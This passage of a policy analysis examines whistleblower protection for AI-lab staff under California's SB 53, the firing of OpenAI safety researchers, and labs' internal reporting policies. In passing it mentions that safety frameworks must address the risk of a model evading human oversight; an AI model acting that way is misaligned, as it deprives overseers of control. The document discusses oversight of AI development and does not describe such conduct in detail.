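Critics concluded that OpenAI had punished whistleblowers. Representative Greg Casar, who later led the House Democrats' letter, said so on the day of the first report, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two co-authors, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch is not a neutral observer, because he founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.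 The argument would be strong if OpenAI had approved the contact, as Balesni says it did. Otherwise it is weaker, because a company can work with an evaluator and still forbid staff to contact the evaluator's researchers through private channels.

#### How the law would apply to them

The three worked on safety teams and were probably covered employees. But SB 53 does not protect what they told METR or Greenblatt, whatever the content, because neither is on the list of recipients. If Balesni had OpenAI's approval, it would help him show that he broke no company policy, but it would not make Greenblatt an authorised recipient under the Act.

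Their internal warnings have a better chance of protection. The researchers say they objected inside OpenAI to new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. Balesni discussed the issue with a board member and a senior executive, who probably qualify as recipients. The content of the warnings is less certain to qualify, because a warning about a type of future design may not describe a specific danger. Wang's broader concern that AI development is moving too fast almost certainly would not qualify.

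If a court accepted that one internal warning was a protected disclosure and had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researchers for their outside contacts anyway. The investigation followed a leak, which gives OpenAI some support. The researchers' case would be stronger if colleagues who used Signal in the same way, but had raised no concerns, kept their jobs. The Journal reports that the security team also questioned other employees, but does not say what happened to them.

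The dismissals may have deterred other staff, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If one of the researchers asked for a temporary order, the court would have to take that fear into account. As of mid-November, no lawsuit by any of them seems to have been reported.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements that give four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to some of its internal resources. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing information from its discussions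 with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Staff now have an approved way to talk to outside experts, but neither the agreement nor SB 53 makes those conversations protected disclosures.

### The case for a narrow law

One argument for the limits in SB 53 is that employees responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed. LawAI accepts this, although it is critical of the Act overall. A technician who sees one alarming test score, for example, may not know that the test is unreliable. But a security engineer or data-centre technician may be the only person to notice a particular fault. Better-informed colleagues can check that person's report afterwards, but only if the person was not too frightened to make it.

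A narrow law also burdens employers less. Each protected report makes it riskier to dismiss the person who made it, because the company may have to justify the dismissal to a high standard. If the law protected every employee who reported any danger, someone who expected to lose her job might make a report in the hope of keeping it. The reasonable-cause requirement limits that tactic but does not prevent it, since a worker can report a real danger for selfish reasons.

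Business groups wanted an even narrower law. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that protection should depend on illegality because that would give companies a clear standard. They wrote that researchers often disagree about what is risky and that phrases such as "specific and substantial danger" are subjective. They added that existing laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protected people who report dangers. That federal law mainly protects reports of fraud and securities violations, so it would not protect a tester who reports that a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

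The groups are right that the wording is vague. The 50-victim threshold makes the problem worse for employees, because they have to predict how many victims an event that has never happened would have. A tester can more easily judge whether a model is seriously dangerous to someone, which is roughly what New York's standard requires.

Protecting secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but not to limit who may make one or to set a minimum number of foreseeable deaths. A tester who tells the Attorney General about a danger to 40 people reveals no more than one who reports a danger to 60. The Act exempts covered employees' reports of catastrophic risk from public records requests, and legislators could extend that exemption to reports of smaller dangers.

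Outside safety organisations are the hardest case because they may understand a danger better than a government office does, but they can also leak. The Journal reports that when Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, it told employees to share information with them, except its models' designs. Legislators could make a similar distinction by protecting disclosures to evaluators a developer has already approved, but protecting disclosures of the most sensitive designs only when they are made to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Under such a rule, Korbak's conversations with METR could have been protected if their content qualified, while messages to a researcher the company had not approved would still have been unprotected.

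## How companies write their internal reporting policies

A tester in California who finds a danger in an unreleased model can tell her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, and the law protects her if her report qualifies. Her company's own policy largely determines who reads the report, how long the review takes and whether anyone investigates.

### What California requires of a reporting channel

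SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic danger and breaches of the Act's transparency rules (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*, 2025). The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response, so it needs a way to write back to someone it can't identify, such as a web portal with a case number. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

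The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it, but the Act does not forbid the company from doing so. A tester who accuses the chief executive of hiding a test result therefore cannot assume that he will never read her report.

A company can meet both of these deadlines and still release a model before any director knows of a reported danger. If a tester reports a danger on 5 January and the company plans to release the model on 20 January, her first update is due in early February, and the directors may not see her report until the end of March. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require the company to postpone a release while it investigates.

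A company's internal reporting channel must accept reports about several breaches that can happen long before a model's release. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. A company that promises a review before staff start using a model widely and then skips it has broken the law, even if it never sells the model.

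The penalties of up to $1 million do not apply directly to a missing or badly run internal reporting channel, because they enforce the transparency chapter and the channel requirement is in the labour chapter. An employee could sue over the channel, but few would want to sue their employer for that, so companies probably face little legal pressure to run it well.

### Who may run the channel

The Act does not define "reasonable", and no court seems to have interpreted the word yet. LawAI argues that employees may be afraid to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. Transformer made a similar criticism of OpenAI's 2024 arrangements, which routed reports through the legal team that would also have to defend the company against them.

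The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by lawyers. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes the center as saying that company lawyers "are not obligated to report those complaints to the government". A lawyer who learns of a serious danger may be free to keep it confidential, though a tester might assume the lawyer has to tell someone outside the company.

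Lawyers' involvement can also hurt the tester if she later sues for retaliation. To prove her case, she may need the messages in which her managers discussed her report. If they were asking a company lawyer for advice, attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, may allow the company to withhold those messages from the court. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy contains no promise not to withhold such messages.

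There are good reasons to involve both lawyers and executives. A lawyer may recognise a breach of SB 53 that an engineer would miss, and will know how to preserve evidence. Executives can postpone a launch, which a junior compliance officer usually cannot do. The legislature required companies to share reports with officers every quarter, so it evidently did not object to executives knowing about them.

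But receiving a quarterly summary is very different from controlling the investigation. The exception for accused officers suggests that a court would hesitate to call a channel reasonable if its only recipient was the person accused. It would be safer for lawyers to advise and executives to act on the findings, while someone with no stake in the launch decides what to investigate. A compliance department can fill that last role only if it is independent. The conflict of interest remains if the department's head reports to the company's top lawyer, who also sets her pay.

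LawAI also criticises the Act for setting no rules on confidentiality. A company may try to work out who sent an anonymous report, and this is easier if only covered employees can use the channel. The sender might then be one of 40 safety staff rather than one of 4,000 employees.

### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its scaling policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports about the officer's conduct go to the company's president.

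The officer should understand a technical report and have the authority to act on it, but he may also have helped make the decision it criticises. A tester who reports that a set of tests was too weak may not be accusing him of anything, so her report would go to him even if he had approved the tests. Sending some reports to the president does not fully answer LawAI's objection, because she is an executive too. SB 53 adds a safeguard by requiring large frontier developers to show their directors the reports that the Act covers, whoever handles them first.

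Under Anthropic's policy, an informal conversation is not a report and does not trigger an investigation. This lets colleagues discuss a doubtful test result without starting a formal process. But an engineer who tells her manager in a chat message that the team skipped a test may wait weeks for an answer, not realizing that nobody has opened a case. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, so her message could still be a protected disclosure. She can avoid the confusion by stating in writing that she is making a report under the policy.

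Anthropic's policy sets no fixed deadline for investigations, so the company could start selling a model before it decides whether it broke its own rules. Contractors get weaker terms than employees, and AIWI was unsure how the policy applied to them and to research partners. Anthropic refers to a broader policy for reports of other misconduct and lawbreaking, but had not published it when AIWI wrote.

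Anthropic revised its reporting policy in February 2026 to match version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Revisions to the RSP can change what counts as a breach that a whistleblower could report. For example, if Anthropic removed a testing commitment from the RSP in July, a tester who saw the company skip that test in August would have no breach of the RSP to report.

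Anthropic says on its transparency page, updated on 23 July 2026, that it complies with California's SB 53 through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The framework covers cyberattacks, for example, while the RSP's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. On the same page, Anthropic describes the anonymous channel as "specifically for reporting potential violations" of commitments under the RSP.

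Suppose a tester learns that Anthropic skipped a cybersecurity test that the compliance framework requires. The company may have broken the law, and if it is a large frontier developer, SB 53 requires it to let her report this anonymously. But the page's description of the anonymous channel does not cover her report. Anthropic may well accept the report through that channel or under its unpublished policy. It could remove the doubt by adding the compliance framework to the description.

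Before deployment, the anonymous channel covers breaches of any RSP commitment that applies to testing or internal use, but it is less useful for dangers the RSP does not address. Anthropic also has an internal forum for suggestions and general concerns, though the page does not describe it as anonymous. A third channel, for emergencies, deals with harmful uses of the company's services, so it is likely to matter more after release.

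### OpenAI's policy and its 2026 revision

OpenAI set up its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before the controversy over its exit agreements, according to OpenAI (2026). The company published its reporting policy that October and replaced it with a much longer version on 12 January 2026. In July 2026 its website still presented the January version as current.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) mainly covered misconduct. Its only AI safety examples were violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The company treated objections to "research and product roadmap or launches" as concerns about business decisions and referred them to the teams responsible. A tester's complaint that a launch was dangerous might therefore have gone to the people planning it.

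OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) creates a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns". It includes any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society, and has no minimum number of victims. The examples include breaches of the company's Preparedness Framework, gaps in testing or launch procedures, and new risks from a model's capabilities. Most of these can arise before deployment. The main changes were:

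| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A danger that breaks no rule | Goes to the team responsible for the subject | Compliance reviews it with relevant experts |
| Who runs the process | Several departments, with Legal as a contact for reports and questions | Compliance, which also manages the Integrity Line |
| Feedback to the reporter | At the company's discretion | For misconduct, a target of two working days to acknowledge a report and 30 days for an update; for safety concerns, notice when the review ends |
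| Trying to identify an anonymous reporter | Forbidden | No explicit ban in the general terms |
| Reports to outside authorities | Allowed to agencies that enforce laws | Also allowed to Congress, with a link to the California Attorney General's hotline |

OpenAI's 2026 policy drops the 2024 version's ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters, which is a step backwards. Under the new version, the company cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify anyone and must respect requests for anonymity. But a manager could still try to guess who wrote a report from its contents, which the 2024 wording would have forbidden. OpenAI also promises staff in the EU, but not those in San Francisco, that it will not reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised personnel without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires it.

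#### Two ways of handling a report

When OpenAI investigates misconduct, an investigator checks documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. For safety concerns, Compliance checks whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. It may decide that this is the case, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation.

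One argument for checking that the right people have heard a concern, rather than formally investigating it, is that compliance officers are rarely qualified to decide whether a model is safe. Researchers often disagree in good faith, and investigating each disagreement would be slow and might make colleagues defensive. Checking who has heard the concern is quick and could fix the common problem of bad news not reaching the people in charge.

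The policy does not help when the people in charge have been told of a problem and made a bad decision, as reportedly happened with two employees' warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Under the policy, Compliance could have closed the review after concluding that the right people had made the decision.

How OpenAI handles an internal report may depend on how the employee words it. Intentional violations of the company's safety policies count as misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed as an example of a safety concern. An employee who writes that her team "did not finish" a required test may get a review with no deadline. If she writes that her manager knowingly skipped it, she is more likely to get an investigation and an update within 30 days. She would need grounds for the second claim, but the policy contains no warning that making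 it could change how her report is handled.

AIWI praises the new timelines but doesn't mention that they appear only in the section on misconduct. It does note that OpenAI's policy omits several SB 53 requirements, including monthly updates and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, and must for reports that SB 53 covers, but a tester who has read only the policy may not know that she is entitled to monthly updates from the company.

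OpenAI goes further than the Act in one respect, by opening its anonymous channel to everyone who works for it, including contractors. A data-centre engineer therefore does not have to work out whether she is a covered employee before using it.

#### What the promises are worth

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as having a reasonable belief. A tester who honestly relies on one doubtful transcript can't be sure that this promise protects her, just as she can't be sure that SB 53 does. She isn't acting in bad faith as the policy defines it, but her belief might not count as reasonable.

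A company's promise to protect whistleblowers may not be enforceable, even if it clearly covers the employee. AIWI warns that internal policies create legal rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful. Suppose OpenAI dismissed a tester for warning that a model's medical advice, given in separate conversations, could kill 20 people. Her warning would count as a safety concern under OpenAI's policy but would not meet SB 53's threshold, so she might have no claim unless the advice also broke a law.

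The policy also restricts how a tester can gather evidence and whom she can tell. It classes unauthorised disclosure to outsiders and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, similar to OpenAI's allegations against the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. Removing company documents from the company's computer systems is also misconduct, unless the law protects it. If she emails herself a copy of her results before reporting them, she could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is sensible for this reason alone.

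### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

There is less evidence about other developers, and much of it comes from the companies' own answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. The answers predate Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's revision. Google DeepMind cited Google's public code of conduct and several internal whistleblowing policies. It reported that these cover breaches of its safety framework, pressure to lower safety standards, and credible concerns about conduct that breaks no specific policy. It also reported the most generous timetable, with an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. It said whistleblowers may go to regulators or other outsiders if it misses a deadline.

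If those answers are accurate, a Google DeepMind tester would have better terms before deployment than staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. But outsiders cannot check the internal policies, and OpenAI's answers give reason for caution. OpenAI told the institute that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy, but the 2024 text, then in force, hardly supports that. OpenAI also claimed full protection for disclosures to outsiders. The question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. It did admit that it had no timelines. Companies can easily read their own policies generously when they fill in such forms, even if they do not mean to mislead.

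xAI reported a non-public policy that covers only violations of laws and regulations. Staff can report to their manager, the legal or human resources department, or an authority, and the policy allows anonymous reports without specifying technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. SB 53 has widened what such a policy covers. If xAI is a large frontier developer, a tester there could report a test skipped in breach of its safety framework as a violation of law. She would still have no clear way under the policy to report a danger that the framework missed, so she would have to rely on the channel that SB 53 requires.

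The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing, and the institute published no answers from Meta. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded when Transformer asked in December 2025 about their approach to whistleblowing.

### Refusing work and delaying a launch

A tester who has reported a danger may not want to keep working on the model while she waits for an answer. OpenAI's 2026 policy forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct, so she could refuse to sign a document falsely stating that the team had completed a test. The policy does not give her a right to refuse work on a model just because she thinks it is dangerous. Anthropic's public description of its reporting channels does not mention refusing work.

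Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars retaliation against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law. At a large frontier developer, this should protect an engineer who refuses to help staff start using a model before a review that the safety framework requires. SB 53's ban on retaliation covers disclosures but does not mention refusals, so an engineer who refuses work that is dangerous but legal has no clear protection.

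An employee can ask for a launch to be delayed, but OpenAI's policy does not require the company to wait while it reviews her concern. The review has no deadline, so the company could release the model before the review is finished. Automatically delaying a launch for every report would be hard to justify, because false alarms would also cause delays and a disgruntled employee could file a report just to hold up a launch.

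A less burdensome rule would require whoever approves a release to confirm in writing that they have read every open safety report about the model. That would take an hour or two and would make it harder for them to claim later that they did not know about a reported problem. Companies could reserve automatic delays for steps they cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

### How hotlines work in practice

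The best evidence that a written policy can differ from practice comes from outside the AI industry. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 firms by sending each firm four inquiries about alleged misconduct. Two of the four concerned financial matters, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good*. About a fifth of the firms had impediments that made it harder to report, and about 10%, possibly including some of the same firms, did not respond in a timely way.

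Most of the hotlines worked, in that someone could make a report and get a reply. The study is less informative about what matters most to an AI tester. It did not test whether firms could judge a technical warning, and a prompt reply does not mean that a firm will fix the problem or avoid retaliating against the reporter. AI developers' hotlines may be better or worse than those in the sample, and no one seems to have published a similar test of them.

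A fault in a reporting channel for catastrophic risks could go unnoticed for longer than one in a general channel, because few people will use it. If a company receives 200 harassment and fraud complaints a year, someone will soon notice that the web form is broken, but a form that receives two reports a year about dangerous models could be broken for months. Companies could reduce this risk with little effort by sending a test report through the channel every month and checking that the right person answers it.

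Employees who use a working hotline can still face retaliation. According to AIWI's 2025 article, 75% of successful whistleblowers at the SEC in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. Suppose 20 out of 100 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. If 75 of the 100 had reported internally first, including 19 of the 20 who suffered retaliation, the retaliation rate would be about 25% for internal reporters and 4% for the rest, a ratio of about six to one. Soltes found that 83% of people using the SEC's hotline had first raised their concern internally, which would lower the ratio to about four to one.

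These ratios are rough because the percentages describe different groups of people, and they do not show that internal channels cause retaliation. An employer can punish a whistleblower only if it knows or suspects who she is, and it is more likely to know if she has already complained to her manager. Anonymity is therefore especially valuable for internal reports, which makes OpenAI's decision to drop its ban on trying to identify anonymous whistleblowers harder to defend.

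## How staff are told of their rights, and whether they understand them

For a reporting policy to affect what a tester does about a dangerous model, the company must have one, and the tester must receive it, understand it and trust it. Each of these conditions needs different evidence, because a company can have a good policy that its testers have never read.

| Condition | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
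|---|---|---|
| The policy exists | The dated text | A company's statement that it has one |
| Staff have received it | Delivery records for every covered employee, including new starters and people who changed jobs | A page on the company's internal website |
| Staff understand it | Correct answers to short practice cases | A signed acknowledgement |
| Staff trust it | An anonymous survey by an outsider that most staff answer | A low number of reports, which could mean few problems or a lot of fear |

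Most public evidence concerns the first row. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked companies 16 questions, none about whether staff have received the policy or could explain it.

A signed acknowledgement is weak evidence that an employee understood the notice. Suppose all 200 of a company's testers acknowledge a notice about SB 53, but 120 of them then wrongly answer in a quiz that the Act would protect a report to METR. More than half of the testers could make an unprotected report by mistake, even though the company notified all of them.

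### What SB 53 requires

The text that the California Legislature enacted requires every frontier developer, large or not, to give "clear notice" to all covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities". The company must do so "including by doing either" of two things:

- **Posting:** it keeps a notice on display at all times in any workplace it maintains, makes sure that new covered employees receive an equivalent notice, and makes sure that remote ones receive one "periodically".
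- **Yearly notice:** at least once a year, it gives each covered employee a written notice and makes sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

The California statute requires employers to inform covered employees of their rights through either a poster or a yearly notice. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a summary for employers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, presents both as compulsory and says that employers owe notice to "all employees".

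A company that follows the firm's version will harmlessly do more than the law requires, but an employee who relies on it could get into trouble. For example, a software engineer with no safety role might conclude that SB 53 protects her if she reports a danger, when California law would protect her only if she reported a violation. SB 53 also does not require her employer to tell her about that narrower right, although she may see a general notice about California's whistleblower law.

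The company has to decide who should receive the yearly notice, so an engineer who is unsure whether she is a covered employee can treat receiving it as decent evidence that her employer thinks she is. If she doesn't receive one, she may still be covered, because a company cannot narrow the legal definition by leaving her off a list.

The section gives employees hardly any "responsibilities", so it is unclear what a notice should say about them. A company might use that part of the notice for reminders about confidentiality, which could frighten the employees it is meant to inform.

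SB 53's $1 million penalties do not apply when a developer fails to notify staff of their rights or to set up a reporting channel. An employee could sue, but one who never received the notice is unlikely to know that.

Illinois offers developers the same choice between a poster and a yearly notice from 1 January 2027, according to METR.

### A tester hired just after the yearly notice

Suppose a company sends its yearly notice on 11 January 2027 and a tester starts work the next day. If the company doesn't send another notice until 11 January 2028, she will work for 364 days without one.

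Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 two months later. At that pace, the tester could work on about six releases before anyone told her what she may report. Anthropic may well inform new staff when they arrive, but SB 53's yearly option does not expressly require it to.

The wait could be longer if "once each year" means once in each calendar year. A company could then send one notice in January 2027 and the next in December 2028, so a tester hired in February 2027 would wait 22 months.

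The general duty of clear notice probably closes this gap. The Act requires notice to "all covered employees", and the word "including" suggests that the two options are only part of the duty. The legislature also told courts to interpret the Act liberally. It would be hard to argue that a company gave a tester clear notice if it told her nothing for 11 months.

The company could reasonably argue that the yearly option doesn't require notice on arrival. Only the posting option mentions new covered employees, so legislators evidently chose to require notice on arrival only under that option. The word "either" would also mean little if a company could follow one option exactly and still break the law. No court seems to have ruled on this question.

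An engineer who moves from building data centres to testing models has the same problem. The move makes her a new covered employee, so a company that relies on posters must give her a notice at that point, but one that relies on yearly notices can argue that she has to wait for the next one. Adding a one-page notice to the paperwork for new starters and transfers would remove the doubt at almost no cost.

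### When a notice is most useful

If a company tells a tester about her whistleblower rights when it hires her, she gets the notice before she has seen anything to report. She usually signs her confidentiality agreement at about the same time, so the company can explain the exceptions to the agreement along with its terms. But forms about pensions and parking will also need her attention, and she may have forgotten the notice by the time she needs it.

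When a company starts its first large training run, staff can learn from a notice that SB 53 now protects them, which they may have no other way of knowing. Notices for later runs would only be reminders, since staff's rights would not change.

If a company notifies staff of their rights before a deployment decision, testers get the notice when they have fresh results and a warning can still change the launch. The notice should go out when final testing begins, because a tester who receives it the day before the decision may not have time to write a report. If this were the only notice, it would come too late for dangers during training and internal use, and staff would never get one for a model that the company did not release.

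Frequent notices take little time. If 200 staff each spend five minutes on a notice for each of six releases a year, the total is 100 hours. The greater risk is that people stop reading a message they receive every two months. They would probably read it more closely if it named the model, the date of the decision and the person to contact.

A company has its last chance to tell a tester where her protection ends when she leaves. SB 53 protects employees, and it is doubtful that it covers a report she makes after she has left. If she knows this, she can report a danger while she still works there. She may also have to sign new papers, which can restrict what she says, as OpenAI's exit agreements showed in 2024. A covered employee who signs on her last day is still an employee, so SB 53 forbids the company from including a term that stops her from making a protected report.

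Ganz and Koch want much stronger whistleblower laws than California's, but on how to tell staff their rights, their guide only repeats the choice in the state's SB 53 between a poster and a yearly notice. Requiring notice at hiring would be a modest addition and would settle the argument about new staff. A notice at the start of final testing might prompt more useful reports, though nobody seems to have tested whether it would.

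### What the EU Code of Practice says

METR writes that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to informing their workers every year of their whistleblower policy. The Code's own wording is weaker. Under Measure 8.3, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The measure then gives seven "examples of indicators" of such a culture, joined by "and/or". Four of them bear directly on whistleblowers:

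- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework;
- staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports;
- the company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes it easy to find, for example on its website;
- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

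A signatory that never sent a yearly notice would therefore not automatically break the Code, if it could show a healthy culture in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) also treats the yearly notice as an example.

More surprisingly, the Code presents the promise not to retaliate as an example too. That matters most to staff whom the Whistleblower Directive does not protect, such as a tester in San Francisco. The example is generous in some respects. It covers "any person" who learned the information through work for the company, which seems to include contractors, and it counts negative evaluations and a hostile work environment as retaliation. But it covers only information given to the authorities, not internal reports.

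The Code is more ambitious than SB 53 in one respect, because the staff survey it gives as an example would cover what staff know and whether they feel able to speak. A company can comply with SB 53 by hanging a poster that nobody reads, but that company would do badly in an honest survey. However, the Code suggests asking whether staff understand the safety framework and does not mention asking about their legal rights. The company could also run the survey itself, and Measure 8.3 does not require it to publish the results.

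According to METR, the signatories of the Code's safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign.

### What AI company staff know and trust

In June 2026 AIWI was running an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, that was open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and reporting channels. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results or sample size seem to be public yet.

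The survey's design will make the results hard to generalise. Staff choose whether to take part, and those who have had a bad experience may be keener to answer. The most frightened staff may avoid a survey from an organisation that supports whistleblowers, however anonymous it is. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so most of the answers could come from one company without anyone knowing.

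Suppose 600 of 1,000 safety staff know how to use their company's channel and 400 do not. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second answer the survey, 60 of the 140 respondents will know how, and the survey will put awareness at 43% when the true figure is 60%. Recruiting more people would not correct this if the two groups kept responding at different rates.

AIWI also has to check that anonymous respondents really work at these companies. It asks about trivial details that only insiders would know, looks for contradictory answers and monitors how people move through the survey. These checks are sensible, but a security engineer might notice that the monitoring is in tension with AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection".

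*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, which draws on interviews, reports that many current and former insiders "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' internal reporting systems. One said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". This is a good reason to send a notice to everyone, since a tester who has to ask her manager for the whistleblower policy reveals that she may be considering a report. Another insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. A notice that promises only not to dismiss people would not reassure someone who fears losing interesting work.

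These interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is. They were also part of a campaign for companies to publish their policies, so the campaigners had a reason to look for gaps.

Staff may have good reasons to distrust a policy even if they understand it perfectly. Transformer pointed out the risks of at-will employment and lost payouts at OpenAI, and a clearer notice would not remove them.

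### Whether notices and training lead to more reports

Outside the AI industry, ignorance of whistleblower programmes seems common. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) covers more than 1,000 Americans. Over 40% said they did not know of government programmes that offer whistleblowers confidentiality, legal protection and financial rewards. One in three employees said fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct.

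Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. The survey also asks people what they would do, which may differ from what they do when they find a problem. Still, the survey suggests that better notices would leave a large obstacle to reporting, because some people know where to report but are afraid to.

There is much less evidence that notices or training change behaviour. Some government whistleblower programmes started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them. Soltes's hotline experiment did not test whether employees knew about the hotlines, and the share of frauds that tips uncover cannot show how much a notice would help.

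Comparing reporting at companies that train their staff with reporting at companies that do not could easily mislead. A company that takes training seriously may also have better managers and treat whistleblowers more fairly, and any of these could raise the number of reports.

An AI developer could run a better test on itself by sending a new notice to a random half of its covered employees in January and to the rest in July. Counting reports would probably not be enough, because reports of catastrophic danger should be rare. If one group made two reports and the other four, the difference could easily be chance.

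A short quiz before July would be more informative. The company could ask each tester what she would do if a model helped with a nerve agent and her manager ignored her report, then compare how many people in each group chose a recipient that the law recognises. The quiz would measure understanding, but the company would still need an outside survey to measure trust.

### When a contract contradicts the notice

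A tester may sign a contract that seems to forbid reporting a danger, then receive a notice that she is free to report it. In July 2024, according to Transformer, insiders complained that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said its policy had never tried to bar such disclosures. If that is true, the wording of the agreements still gave some staff the opposite impression.

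Google DeepMind had a similar dispute in Britain in the autumn of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause that bars some staff from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over the company's military work, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it contained no exemption for protected disclosures.

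Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned for similar reasons, told the BBC about the restriction on 21 October. Her interview led some current staff to check their contracts, where they found the same clause. They had evidently either not noticed it when they signed or forgotten about it.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes such clauses void to the extent that they would stop a protected disclosure, which can include a report of a danger to health and safety. The rest of a clause may remain in force, so an employee who reads only her contract can't tell which criticism it can legally forbid. One employee suspected that an unenforceable ban was meant "to basically intimidate people".

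On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also removed the lifetime restriction from new hires' contracts, but not from existing ones. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, current staff want the company to remove the clause from those too. They have a good case, because an executive's promise is easier to withdraw than a contract term.

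The clause also casts doubt on Google DeepMind's 2025 statement to the Future of Life Institute that its agreements limited only public disclosure and left internal reports and reports to regulators "explicitly unrestricted". If Kirsch's description is accurate, the statement was not true of his agreement, unless another document contained the exemption. OpenAI gave a similar answer about its confidentiality clauses, and said it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides had agreed to one. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

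In California, SB 53 overrides an old contract that would stop a protected report, but it does not expressly require the company to rewrite the contract or tell the employee that part of it no longer binds her. A tester could argue that a notice of her rights is not "clear" if it doesn't say whether the law overrides a contract she signed. The company could fix this by adding one sentence to the notice.

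### A notice in plain words

The invented company, which becomes a frontier developer on 1 March 2027 but is not yet a large one, could send its covered employees this notice:

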